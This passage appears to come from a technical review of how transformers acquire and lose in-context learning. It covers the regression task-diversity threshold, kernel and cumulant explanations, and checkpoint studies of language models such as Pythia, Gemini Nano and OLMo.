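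They also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and found the two directions in which these predictions varied most. One direction closely matched the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although the method had no information about either predictor. Networks trained on very few tasks moved straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks rose, their paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way to dMMSE, and above the threshold the networks went to ridge regression and stayed there. The two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

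The explanation works only if memorizing becomes more complex as tasks are added. The measured coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook the coefficient of the ridge-like networks at about the number of tasks where the temporary approach to ridge regression first appeared. Below that number, memorizing was simpler and more accurate, which explains why networks trained on fewer tasks memorized immediately.

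The coefficient then levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the networks may have only partially approximated dMMSE. The evidence has a larger gap above the threshold, where no network ended up memorizing, so the researchers could not measure the complexity of a memorizing solution. The theory also describes Bayesian inference, whereas an optimizer trained these networks. Carroll and colleagues present the theory as a guide to what happens in training and leave the exact principle open.

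### A simpler part of the memorizing predictor

Both of these accounts treat memorizing and generalizing as rival solutions. Turnbull and Simon instead see the generalizing predictor as roughly what a network has learned partway to the memorizing one. They reached this view by studying kernel regression, which predicts a new output as a weighted sum of the training outputs. The weights depend on a fixed measure of how similar the new input is to each training input. In this problem, an input is a whole context together with the new x. A neural network can adapt the features it computes from its input during training, but kernel regression can't.

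A fixed similarity measure makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Turnbull and Simon approximate the target as a sum of polynomials of the numbers in the context. A model using the standard similarity measures they studied learns low-degree components first and needs much more data to learn higher-degree ones.

The target is the memorizing predictor, because it gives the average y for each context in the training data. The amount of a given polynomial in this predictor is therefore the average of that polynomial times y over the training data, which depends on the training tasks only through averages of products of their coefficients. Low-degree polynomials involve products of few coefficients, so their amounts reflect only the broad shape of the set of tasks.

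Cumulants are numbers that describe this shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance when there are several coefficients. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth, for a single coefficient w with mean zero, is

average of w⁴ − 3 × (average of w²)²

The fourth cumulant is positive if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance, and negative if they are rarer. For a coefficient that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, it is 1 − 3 = −2. Tasks with eight coefficients have one fourth cumulant for every choice of four coefficients, with repeats allowed.

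If s is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples in the context, the main components are as follows.

| Degree | What the component combines | What it reflects about the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new input alone | Mean |
| 3 | s and the new input | Mean and covariance |
| 5 | Two copies of s and the new input | Third cumulant |
| 7 | Three copies of s and the new input | Fourth cumulant |

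A normal distribution has no cumulants beyond the second. Ridge regression is optimal for normally distributed tasks, so it has no components that depend on higher cumulants. A finite set of tasks drawn from that distribution almost always has some higher cumulants by chance, and a learner can use them to distinguish the training tasks from others. The memorizing and generalizing predictors therefore agree up to degree 3 if the training tasks have about the same mean and covariance as the distribution they came from. A generalizing predictor becomes a memorizing one by learning the higher components.

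### The factor L/(L + d + 1)

The degree-3 component is simple enough to work out directly. Suppose there are L examples in d dimensions, with standard normal inputs and no noise, and the training tasks have mean zero and vary equally in every direction. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, each term yᵢxᵢ equals w on average, so the sum s averages Lw.

The individual terms scatter widely, however. The average squared length of one term is (d + 2)|w|², and the average dot product of two different terms is |w|². Multiplying out the square of s gives L squared terms and L(L − 1) products of different terms, so its average squared length is

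L(d + 2)|w|² + L(L − 1)|w|² = L(L + d + 1)|w|²

The multiple of s that comes closest to w is the average of w·s divided by the average of |s|². This is L|w|² divided by L(L + d + 1)|w|², or 1/(L + d + 1). The best degree-3 estimate is therefore

ŵ = s / (L + d + 1)

which on average equals w × L/(L + d + 1). For 16 examples in eight dimensions, the factor is 16/25, or 0.64. For 96 examples in three dimensions, it is 0.96.

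Linear attention makes an estimate of the same form, whereas ridge regression also corrects for the particular inputs in the context. In a long context, the inputs cover all directions about equally, so there is little to correct and the two estimates are nearly the same.

In a short context, the degree-3 estimate and ridge regression are quite different. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the degree-3 estimate leaves 36% of the squared length of w unexplained even without noise. By a rough calculation, ridge regression leaves less than 4% at the noise level used by Raventós and colleagues. Their transformers came close to ridge regression above the threshold, so they must compute much more than the degree-3 part. Turnbull and Simon identify another component, of degree 5, that also helps with new tasks and would raise the factor from 0.64 to about 0.85. They conjecture that networks able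 to learn features often learn this component early when the training tasks aren't lopsided. Describing generalization as a low-degree part of memorization is therefore accurate for long contexts but only rough for the regression problem that produced the threshold.

### Generalizing from four tasks

If only the mean and covariance matter, a very small set of well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this in three dimensions with four tasks, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Four vectors with these properties always form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

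A random-features network computes many fixed random functions of its input and learns only how to combine them. Like kernel regression, it can't adapt its features, but it can train on far more data. A network trained with contexts of 96 examples began to use the context after about a million sequences and then predicted new tasks almost perfectly. After a billion sequences, it still hadn't started to memorize the four training tasks, although the theory implies that it eventually would.

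This result shows that generalizing to new tasks doesn't require many training tasks or a specialized circuit such as an induction head. It is much weaker evidence about how many tasks a transformer needs, because a network without feature learning memorizes extremely slowly, and the transformers in the regression experiments memorized much larger sets of tasks in far less training.

In a different experiment, a random-features network did go through every stage. It learned the degree-3 component between about 100,000 and a million sequences, and its error on new tasks was lowest once it had fully learned that component. The error rose again from about 10 million sequences, as the network learned higher-degree components. This network had no competing circuits, so generalization can be lost without such competition.

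### Changing the shape of 256 tasks

The more direct evidence about transformers comes from an experiment that kept the number of tasks at 256 and changed only their shape. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on the eight-dimensional regression problem with 16 examples per context. They adjusted every set of tasks to have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, so that the sets differed only in higher cumulants:

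- An ordinary set consisted of random normal vectors with these adjustments.
- A symmetric set had no third cumulant, and its fourth cumulant was 30% of its original size.
- Another symmetric set had neither a third nor a fourth cumulant.

All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on the ordinary set then began to memorize, and the one trained on the set with a reduced fourth cumulant did so later. The one trained on the set with no fourth cumulant kept generalizing until the end of training. The memorizing predictors for the three sets perform slightly differently on new tasks, but the differences are too small to explain the delay.

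The two symmetric sets give the cleanest comparison, because the ordinary set also differs from them in its third cumulant. A symmetric set contains the negative of each of its vectors, so 128 vectors determine all 256. A symmetric set should therefore be easier to store than the ordinary set, but the transformers memorized it later or not at all.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks follow a normal distribution, not on how many there are. The experiment supports the claim that the shape of the distribution matters when the number of tasks is fixed, but it doesn't show that the number is irrelevant. In ordinary random sets, the number also affects the shape, because larger samples have smaller chance deviations from the normal distribution.

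The normal distribution also can't be the right standard for every problem. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, whose fourth cumulant is large. A transformer that learns this cumulant has learned something that also holds for new tasks. Stated more generally, the claim is that memorization depends on how far the training set departs from the distribution that produced it.

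### Where the accounts disagree

The experiment with 256 tasks is a problem for using program length to measure simplicity. A program for the memorizing predictor needs to store only half of the vectors in a symmetric set, so it should be shorter than the program for an ordinary set. The difference in loss between the two predictors should be about the same for both kinds of set, because 16 examples usually suffice to identify one of 256 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would then predict earlier memorization for the symmetric sets. The local learning coefficient might still fit the result, since it measures how hard a solution is for the network itself, but Carroll and colleagues measured it only for ordinary random sets.

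Kernel theory doesn't fully explain the result either. In kernel regression, when a component appears depends on how easy it is to learn with the given similarity measure, and its size affects only how much it changes the predictions. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% should therefore make memorization less harmful at first, but wouldn't obviously delay it. In a network that adapts its features, a weaker component also gives a weaker training signal, which could explain the delay. Feature learning may therefore be unnecessary for generalization but still have a large effect on when it ends.

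In Gibson and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains, slowing one part of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the head to form first. The slowing didn't change either predictor's loss or the length of its program. A theory based on loss and program length can therefore explain the doubling only by fitting new values of α, β and γ, whereas the speed explanation predicts it directly.

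Explanations based on particular circuits also have limits. The transformers trained on urns had only one layer and never formed an induction head, but they too generalized first and memorized later. Simplicity can explain why the same order appears in different networks, while the speed of each circuit determines where the change happens in a given network.

A weighted average of two finished predictors also can't represent strategies that help each other develop. In image classification, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared partly because it shared components with the strategy that later replaced it.

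### Permanent generalization or unfinished memorization

In the regression experiments, generalization seems to last. In the longest run by Raventós and colleagues, a model trained on about a billion sequences from 4,096 tasks was still getting closer to ridge regression at the end. Wurgaft and colleagues present their own regression runs as a refutation of the conclusion that such models move only towards ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and dMMSE during training, but approached dMMSE faster.

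Both observations can be true of the same network. Its predictions needn't lie on the straight line between ridge regression and dMMSE. Let θ be its position along that line, from 0 at ridge regression to 1 at dMMSE, and let e² be its squared distance from the line. If the squared distance between the two predictors is 1, then

squared distance to ridge regression = θ² + e²

squared distance to dMMSE = (1 − θ)² + e²

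Suppose training raises θ from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers e² from 0.20 to 0.10. The squared distance to ridge regression falls from 0.21 to 0.14, even though the network has moved towards dMMSE. General improvement can therefore hide the start of memorization. The relative distance that Wurgaft and colleagues used removes this effect, because it equals θ when computed from squared distances.

The evidence from Wurgaft and colleagues is not conclusive, because their models may not have passed the threshold as Raventós and colleagues define it. Wurgaft and colleagues judged that the models had passed it because generalization lasted for 100,000 steps, or 12.8 million sequences, but that is only a tenth of the data in the standard run of Raventós and colleagues. The smallest model in that earlier work, which also used 64-number vectors, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Sets of 256 and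 512 tasks may therefore lie below the threshold, where everyone expects models to memorize eventually. This comparison is only approximate, because the models differ in other ways, including noise and context length.

Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first third of training, so a falling rate can't explain why their models stayed near ridge regression. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, however, the error on new tasks was lowest after 28,000 to 40,000 of the 150,000 steps, so these models stopped improving on new tasks early and may have begun to get worse. With 1,024 or more tasks, the error was lowest near the end. A threshold based on the effect of further training might therefore be closer to 1,000 tasks than to 362, although small fluctuations can move the lowest point of a nearly flat curve.

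Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why models above the threshold don't go on to memorize:

- **Too little training:** The error on new tasks reaches its lowest point later when there are more tasks, which fits this explanation. Around the threshold, however, that point still comes well before the end of training, which Carroll and colleagues note as a reason for doubt.
- **Too little capacity:** Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part. But 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 coefficients, compared with 2.65 million weights, so storage alone is an unlikely limit. Computing dMMSE from the stored tasks may be harder than storing them.
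- **Loss of flexibility:** The local learning coefficient fell late in training in all the models, possibly because many internal weights shrank to zero. The networks might then be unable to develop a new solution, or might do so only very slowly.

They reached no firm conclusion.

In Turnbull and Simon's random-features network, memorization began only after at least ten times as much data as the network needed to start generalizing. If transformers above the threshold have a similar delay, even multiplying the training data by eight, as Raventós and colleagues did, could easily be too little to produce memorization. But kernel regression has no fixed limit on what it can store, so the theory can't show that a particular transformer would ever finish memorizing. Gibson and colleagues estimate a limit of 5,000 to 7,000 Markov chains, which implies that some networks never would, but their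 estimate relies on extrapolation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also mention that generalization can last if the two predictors become nearly identical, because the difference in their loss, ΔL, then approaches zero and the time to memorization approaches infinity. This can't explain the regression threshold, where memorizing would still lower the training loss substantially.

The most informative measurement would be θ on the training tasks, in networks well above the threshold that are trained for much longer. Researchers can compute it from saved models using three squared distances. A steady rise towards 1 would mean that these networks generalize only because they have not finished memorizing. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained at a constant learning rate can level off before they fully memorize. Lowering the rate sometimes removed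 the plateau, but the result was sensitive to small changes, such as the length of the warm-up. Researchers could therefore keep the main run at a constant rate and lower the rate on copies of the network before each measurement. If θ still levelled off, and at a higher value in larger networks, the likely cause would be capacity.

Researchers could test capacity more directly by training a network until it memorizes a smaller set of tasks, then gradually adding tasks until the total is above the threshold. If its training loss stayed below that of ridge regression, the network would have enough capacity to memorize them. That would mean ordinary training stays near ridge regression because it is too slow to reach the memorizing solution or gets stuck on the way. If the network returned to ridge regression, that would be evidence for a capacity limit, or at least show that the memorizing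 solution is hard to maintain with so many tasks.

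## Evidence from language models

Several studies have found that language models rely less on their context as training goes on. BERT-style models and Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, lost the ability to handle tokens they had never trained on, and Gemini Nano sometimes ignored its prompt after researchers trained it to memorize eight facts. But none of these studies shows a large language model permanently losing the ability to learn new tasks during ordinary pretraining. Checkpoints of some open models, which are copies saved at different points in training, show that the harder kinds of in-context learning tend to appear late.

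### Why nobody can count the tasks in text

In the regression experiments, researchers chose the number of tasks and could draw new ones from the same distribution, but text has no agreed list of tasks. Translating a contract into French could count as translation, translation into French, or legal translation, and the number of tasks in the training data depends on which label is used. A document can also mix several tasks or switch between them.

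Without a list of a language model's training tasks, researchers can't plot its behaviour against the number of tasks or write down the memorizing and generalizing predictors. They also can't easily confirm that a test task is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) count any fall in loss over the course of a context as in-context learning. They argue that ordinary training necessarily produces such a fall, especially when the training sequences come from different sources. They also show that a model's performance on any task in context depends mathematically on the whole set of tasks in its training data. Their theory mainly covers contexts like those in training, so it explains why models use context at all but doesn't give a threshold for learning new tasks.

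Most experiments instead use prompts that a model can't answer from stored knowledge, because they contain invented words, arbitrary labels or statements that contradict what it has memorized. A model can fail these tests for different reasons, so it helps to separate three claims. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Liz lives in London.

- Context use declines if the model relies less on its prompt than it did earlier in training. This can be harmless, since a prompt that places Liz in London no longer adds anything.
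- A stored answer overrides the context if the prompt places Liz in Toronto and the model still answers London.
- Learning of new tasks is lost if the model can no longer apply a rule that it finds only in the prompt, even when it has no stored answer to compete with that rule.

Only the loss of new-task learning would match what happens in regression when a transformer moves from ridge regression to dMMSE.

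### Familiar words and new tokens

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) distinguishes two forms of in-context learning. Conditional in-context learning works only with trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Structural in-context learning still works after researchers replace one or more embeddings with random numbers. People do something similar when they read "the gluck is wug" and infer that "gluck" is a noun.

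The main test used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models with public checkpoints. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. At each checkpoint, Anand and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the network's internal vectors for words in ordinary sentences. They then applied the probe to sentences such as "The dog is happy". Some sentences used the 1,500 most common nouns and adjectives, and some used the 1,500 least common. In other sentences, they put the words in the wrong places ("The happy is dog") or replaced them with random vectors.

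With random vectors, the accuracy of the probe on the seventh layer rose early in training and then fell to chance. For ordinary words, the benefit of context faded over a much longer period, becoming negligible sooner for common words than for rare ones. Anand and colleagues measured this benefit as the probe's accuracy on the seventh layer minus its accuracy on the embeddings, which contain no information from the context. In sentences with misplaced words, the probe's predictions came to depend more on the word itself and less on its position.

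The results for ordinary words are evidence that the network comes to use context less, but not that it has lost the ability to use it. As the embeddings come to contain each word's part of speech, context has less to add. Calling "happy" an adjective in "The happy is dog" isn't clearly a mistake either. The result for random vectors comes closer to showing that the network has lost the ability, although the probe could explain part of it. A probe trained on ordinary words may learn to read the part of speech stored in their embeddings, and would then fail on random vectors even if the network still inferred the answer from context.

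A test on Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. The prompt has the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with letters of the alphabet as the terms, and the model is correct if it gives Z a higher probability than Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When Anand and colleagues replaced X with an untrained token, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50% expected by chance, which means the model came to prefer Y, the letter that follows "X are" in the first sentence. It may still have been copying from the context but no longer combining the two premises.

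The same model thus got better at the task with familiar symbols while getting worse at it with unfamiliar ones. It seems to have lost the ability to process untrained embeddings, which is narrower than the ability to learn a new task. In a smaller model, Anand and colleagues found that trained embeddings form clusters by part of speech, far from their random starting values, so later layers stop receiving vectors that look random. An invented word in a prompt usually consists of familiar tokens, so the loss matters less there than for "glitch tokens", which occur so rarely in training that some models respond bizarrely when asked to repeat them.

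### Resetting the embeddings

Anand and colleagues preserved structural in-context learning with active forgetting, an existing method that resets all the embeddings to random values at regular intervals. The resets keep erasing the network's stored information about individual words, so it has to use the context.

One experiment used a six-layer BERT-style model and an artificial language with 10,000 words. The model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective and then produce a matching pattern of words. Either answer was possible for 10% of the words. Without any ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged.

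Under ordinary training, accuracy on random tokens peaked early and then collapsed, whether word frequencies were equal or skewed. When the embeddings were reset every 1,000 steps, accuracy was nearly perfect by the end of training, but the model couldn't store anything in its embeddings. Temporary forgetting addresses this by stopping the resets after a set number of steps. The model then memorized common words and still handled random tokens from their context, even though training no longer forced it to use a general method. Increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the loss of structural learning.

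A variant of the method worked on GPT-2 large after it had been pretrained. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step and restoring the original embeddings afterwards. Its accuracy on syllogisms with an untrained token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with untrained tokens far below chance. The fast recovery suggests that GPT-2 already had most of the abilities the problem required and mainly had to learn to handle unfamiliar vectors.

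### Eight facts in Gemini Nano

Chan and colleagues (2024), who also modeled a gate between in-weights and in-context predictors, give the clearest demonstration of a stored answer overriding the context. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Four of the people and their cities had real names, and the other four had invented ones. The questions gave no clue to the answers, so the model could only memorize them.

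The researchers then put a contradictory statement before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", where Kjheergg is an invented city. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The table gives its answers after fine-tuning.

| Person | City in the training data | Answer without context | Answer when the prompt says Kjheergg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg |
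| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg |
| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg |

The fine-tuned model followed the prompt four times, gave the memorized city twice and produced a garbled name twice. For Kaitlyn, the probability of "Kjheergg" fell from almost 100% to about 8%, and that of "Kingston" rose to about 89%. The model had failed to memorize the cities for Vzbiik and Mmojkr, and it followed the prompt for both. One would expect this if memorized answers cause the interference, but eight questions are too few to establish a pattern.

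When the prompt named a familiar city, Toronto, instead of Kjheergg, the model nearly always followed the prompt, though it still placed Wiesa in Warsaw. Some of the failures with Kjheergg may therefore come from difficulty copying a strange name, which would also explain the garbled answers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can be transient even in real language models. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they asked only about the eight people in the fine-tuning data. To test whether the model had lost a general ability, they would have needed to ask about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning on eight questions that never require the context is also very different from pretraining on varied text.

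### When context and stored knowledge disagree

Language models often follow the prompt when it contradicts a stored fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests of five models in which the prompt contained one passage that contradicted a stored fact, and the models were not first asked to recall that fact. Four of the five followed the passage at least 94% of the time, even for facts in the high-certainty group. The paper also cites earlier work in which six models stopped giving a correct stored answer in over 60% of cases when given an irrelevant passage.

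How much a model relies on stored knowledge rather than context depends on the prompt and the task. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when the two conflict, models rely more on stored knowledge as the context gets longer. According to *Task Matters* (2025), conflicts substantially reduce performance on tasks that require a lot of stored knowledge but have little effect on other tasks. A single test with contradictory facts is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can use its context in general.

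Training can also shift the balance between context and stored knowledge. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model to respond to requests. Models first relied more on the context, as the researchers had expected, and then less. The decrease began quite early, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. This resembles the rise and fall of in-context learning in the image experiments. But the effect is clearest when the context contradicts stored knowledge, so it is better evidence that stored answers override the context than that models lose the ability to learn new tasks.

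A related loss depends on the format of the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models got worse at extracting information from text the user supplied when the prompt used the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If the loss appears only with the template, the models must still have the ability.

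The training data are a likely explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), examined three instruction datasets and found that few examples depended on context supplied by the user. Models trained on them may learn to give the user's text less weight. Marking the context-dependent examples during fine-tuning improved performance on context-dependent tasks. The number of different instructions is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity in instruction tuning. A dataset can contain thousands of different requests but give a model little practice at learning from context if the model can answer them from memory.

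Training can also make a model depend too much on its context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Models trained with more context were more accurate when the test prompt contained supporting information, but they generally did worse when the prompt lacked such information or contradicted the correct answer.

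### Open models during pretraining

The memorizing and generalizing predictors correspond most closely to task recognition and task learning in language models. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task and then relies on stored knowledge, while in task learning it relies on the examples alone.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked task recognition and task learning in open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia and OLMo-7B. They tested 17 checkpoints of each model on 16 classification datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. To measure task recognition, they gave the examples random labels, which still reveal the kind of task but not the right answers. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn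 from the examples what each symbol meant.

Both abilities fluctuated during training, and they often moved in opposite directions. This happened in 37.5% of the intervals between checkpoints for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and in 56% for MiniCPM-2B. Wang, Tang and colleagues interpret this as competition between the two abilities, but the evidence is weak. Two scores that fluctuate independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, or somewhat less after excluding very small changes, as the researchers did. The figure for Pythia-6.9B also varied from 12.5% to 53% depending on how many checkpoints they used.

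They then combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, one chosen for its task recognition and the other for its task learning. This pair reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for a single model. But combining two randomly chosen checkpoints gave 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions rather than from recovering lost abilities. The study doesn't report a lasting loss of task learning, and accuracy with correct labels was highest at the end of training.

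*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses invented rules for a stricter test. Each prompt defines word endings and then asks for a combination the model hasn't seen. The words and endings change in every prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help. For example, a prompt might establish that "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak, show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and then ask for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

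Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules.

Yang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They blocked attention to different parts of the prompt to see how much each part influenced the answer. The requested word ("many" in the example) began to have more influence than the closest example between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among four possible answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it didn't begin to produce the right form without options until about 3.6 trillion.

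They then looked at 16 other training runs with public checkpoints. Four ended with accuracy above the criterion, one succeeded partially and 11 stayed below it. Some runs had setbacks. In OLMo-2-13B, the requested word gained control early but lost it for a while, and in SmolLM3 the closest example later regained some of its influence. SmolLM3 still ended above the criterion, so this partial reversal didn't remove the ability.

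Further training experiments show that models need practice with a particular use of context to learn it. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B on another billion tokens of text containing passages that define a term and later use it, but the model kept copying the closest example. It did learn to produce the right forms from artificial documents that defined word endings and then tested them. Exercises made from real documents improved its performance when prompts gave labels new meanings, but didn't help with word endings. Even if the tasks in text could be counted, the count would therefore be of limited use, because what a model learns depends on which uses of context its training rewards.

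Other checkpoints show a similar order of development. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes tests of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. Only the larger model learned to retrieve a label by an item's class, and it did so much later, with 67% accuracy after 630 billion tokens. It still preferred the right label at 3.9 trillion. Pythia-1.4B was at chance on this task at all six checkpoints, so its results can't show whether the ability would fade.

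### Why the ability may last in language models

In the image experiments, a model that had memorized every label could answer every training question without its context, but a language model can't predict all of its training text this way. Chan and colleagues point out that the start of a document provides no useful context, so a model has to draw on stored knowledge there, while later passages often depend on what came before. A story names its own characters, and a contract defines its own terms. A model can't learn what those names and terms refer to by memorizing other documents. This is probably the strongest reason to expect in-context learning to last, because some of the training loss always depends on it. Stored answers can still override the context on well-known facts.

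Rare items and skewed frequencies, both common in text, slowed the decline of in-context learning in the image experiments. In MultiBERTs, the benefit of context also declined more slowly for rare words. But rare items and skew may only delay the decline, and too much skew can do harm. In Anand and colleagues' artificial language, models trained with a Zipfian exponent of 1.5 memorized the common words and failed completely on the rarest ones.

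A combination of data properties may matter more than any one of them. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) reports that language models trained on controlled text learned to use both kinds of knowledge reliably only when the data had repeated information within documents, some inconsistency within documents and skewed frequencies. These features resemble the bursty sequences, multiple labels and Zipfian classes that encouraged in-context learning in the image experiments. The paper also reports the same training dynamics in real pretraining, which is some of the best evidence that the findings on data carry over to language. However, it is about factual knowledge, not the number of tasks.

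Weight decay is a less convincing explanation. In the image experiments, a similar penalty preserved in-context learning but reduced recall. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, weight decay did little to preserve structural learning.

Finally, pretraining may end before in-context learning starts to fade. The image models lost it only after training far beyond the point where they acquired it. OLMo-2-7B learned to produce the missing word forms at about 3.6 trillion tokens, close to its last tested checkpoint, which leaves little time to observe a decline. Researchers could look for one by continuing to train such a model on the same mix of text and regularly testing it with new rules expressed in familiar words. Testing the same checkpoints with facts that contradict the model's stored answers would show whether those answers start to override the context while the model can still learn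 new rules.
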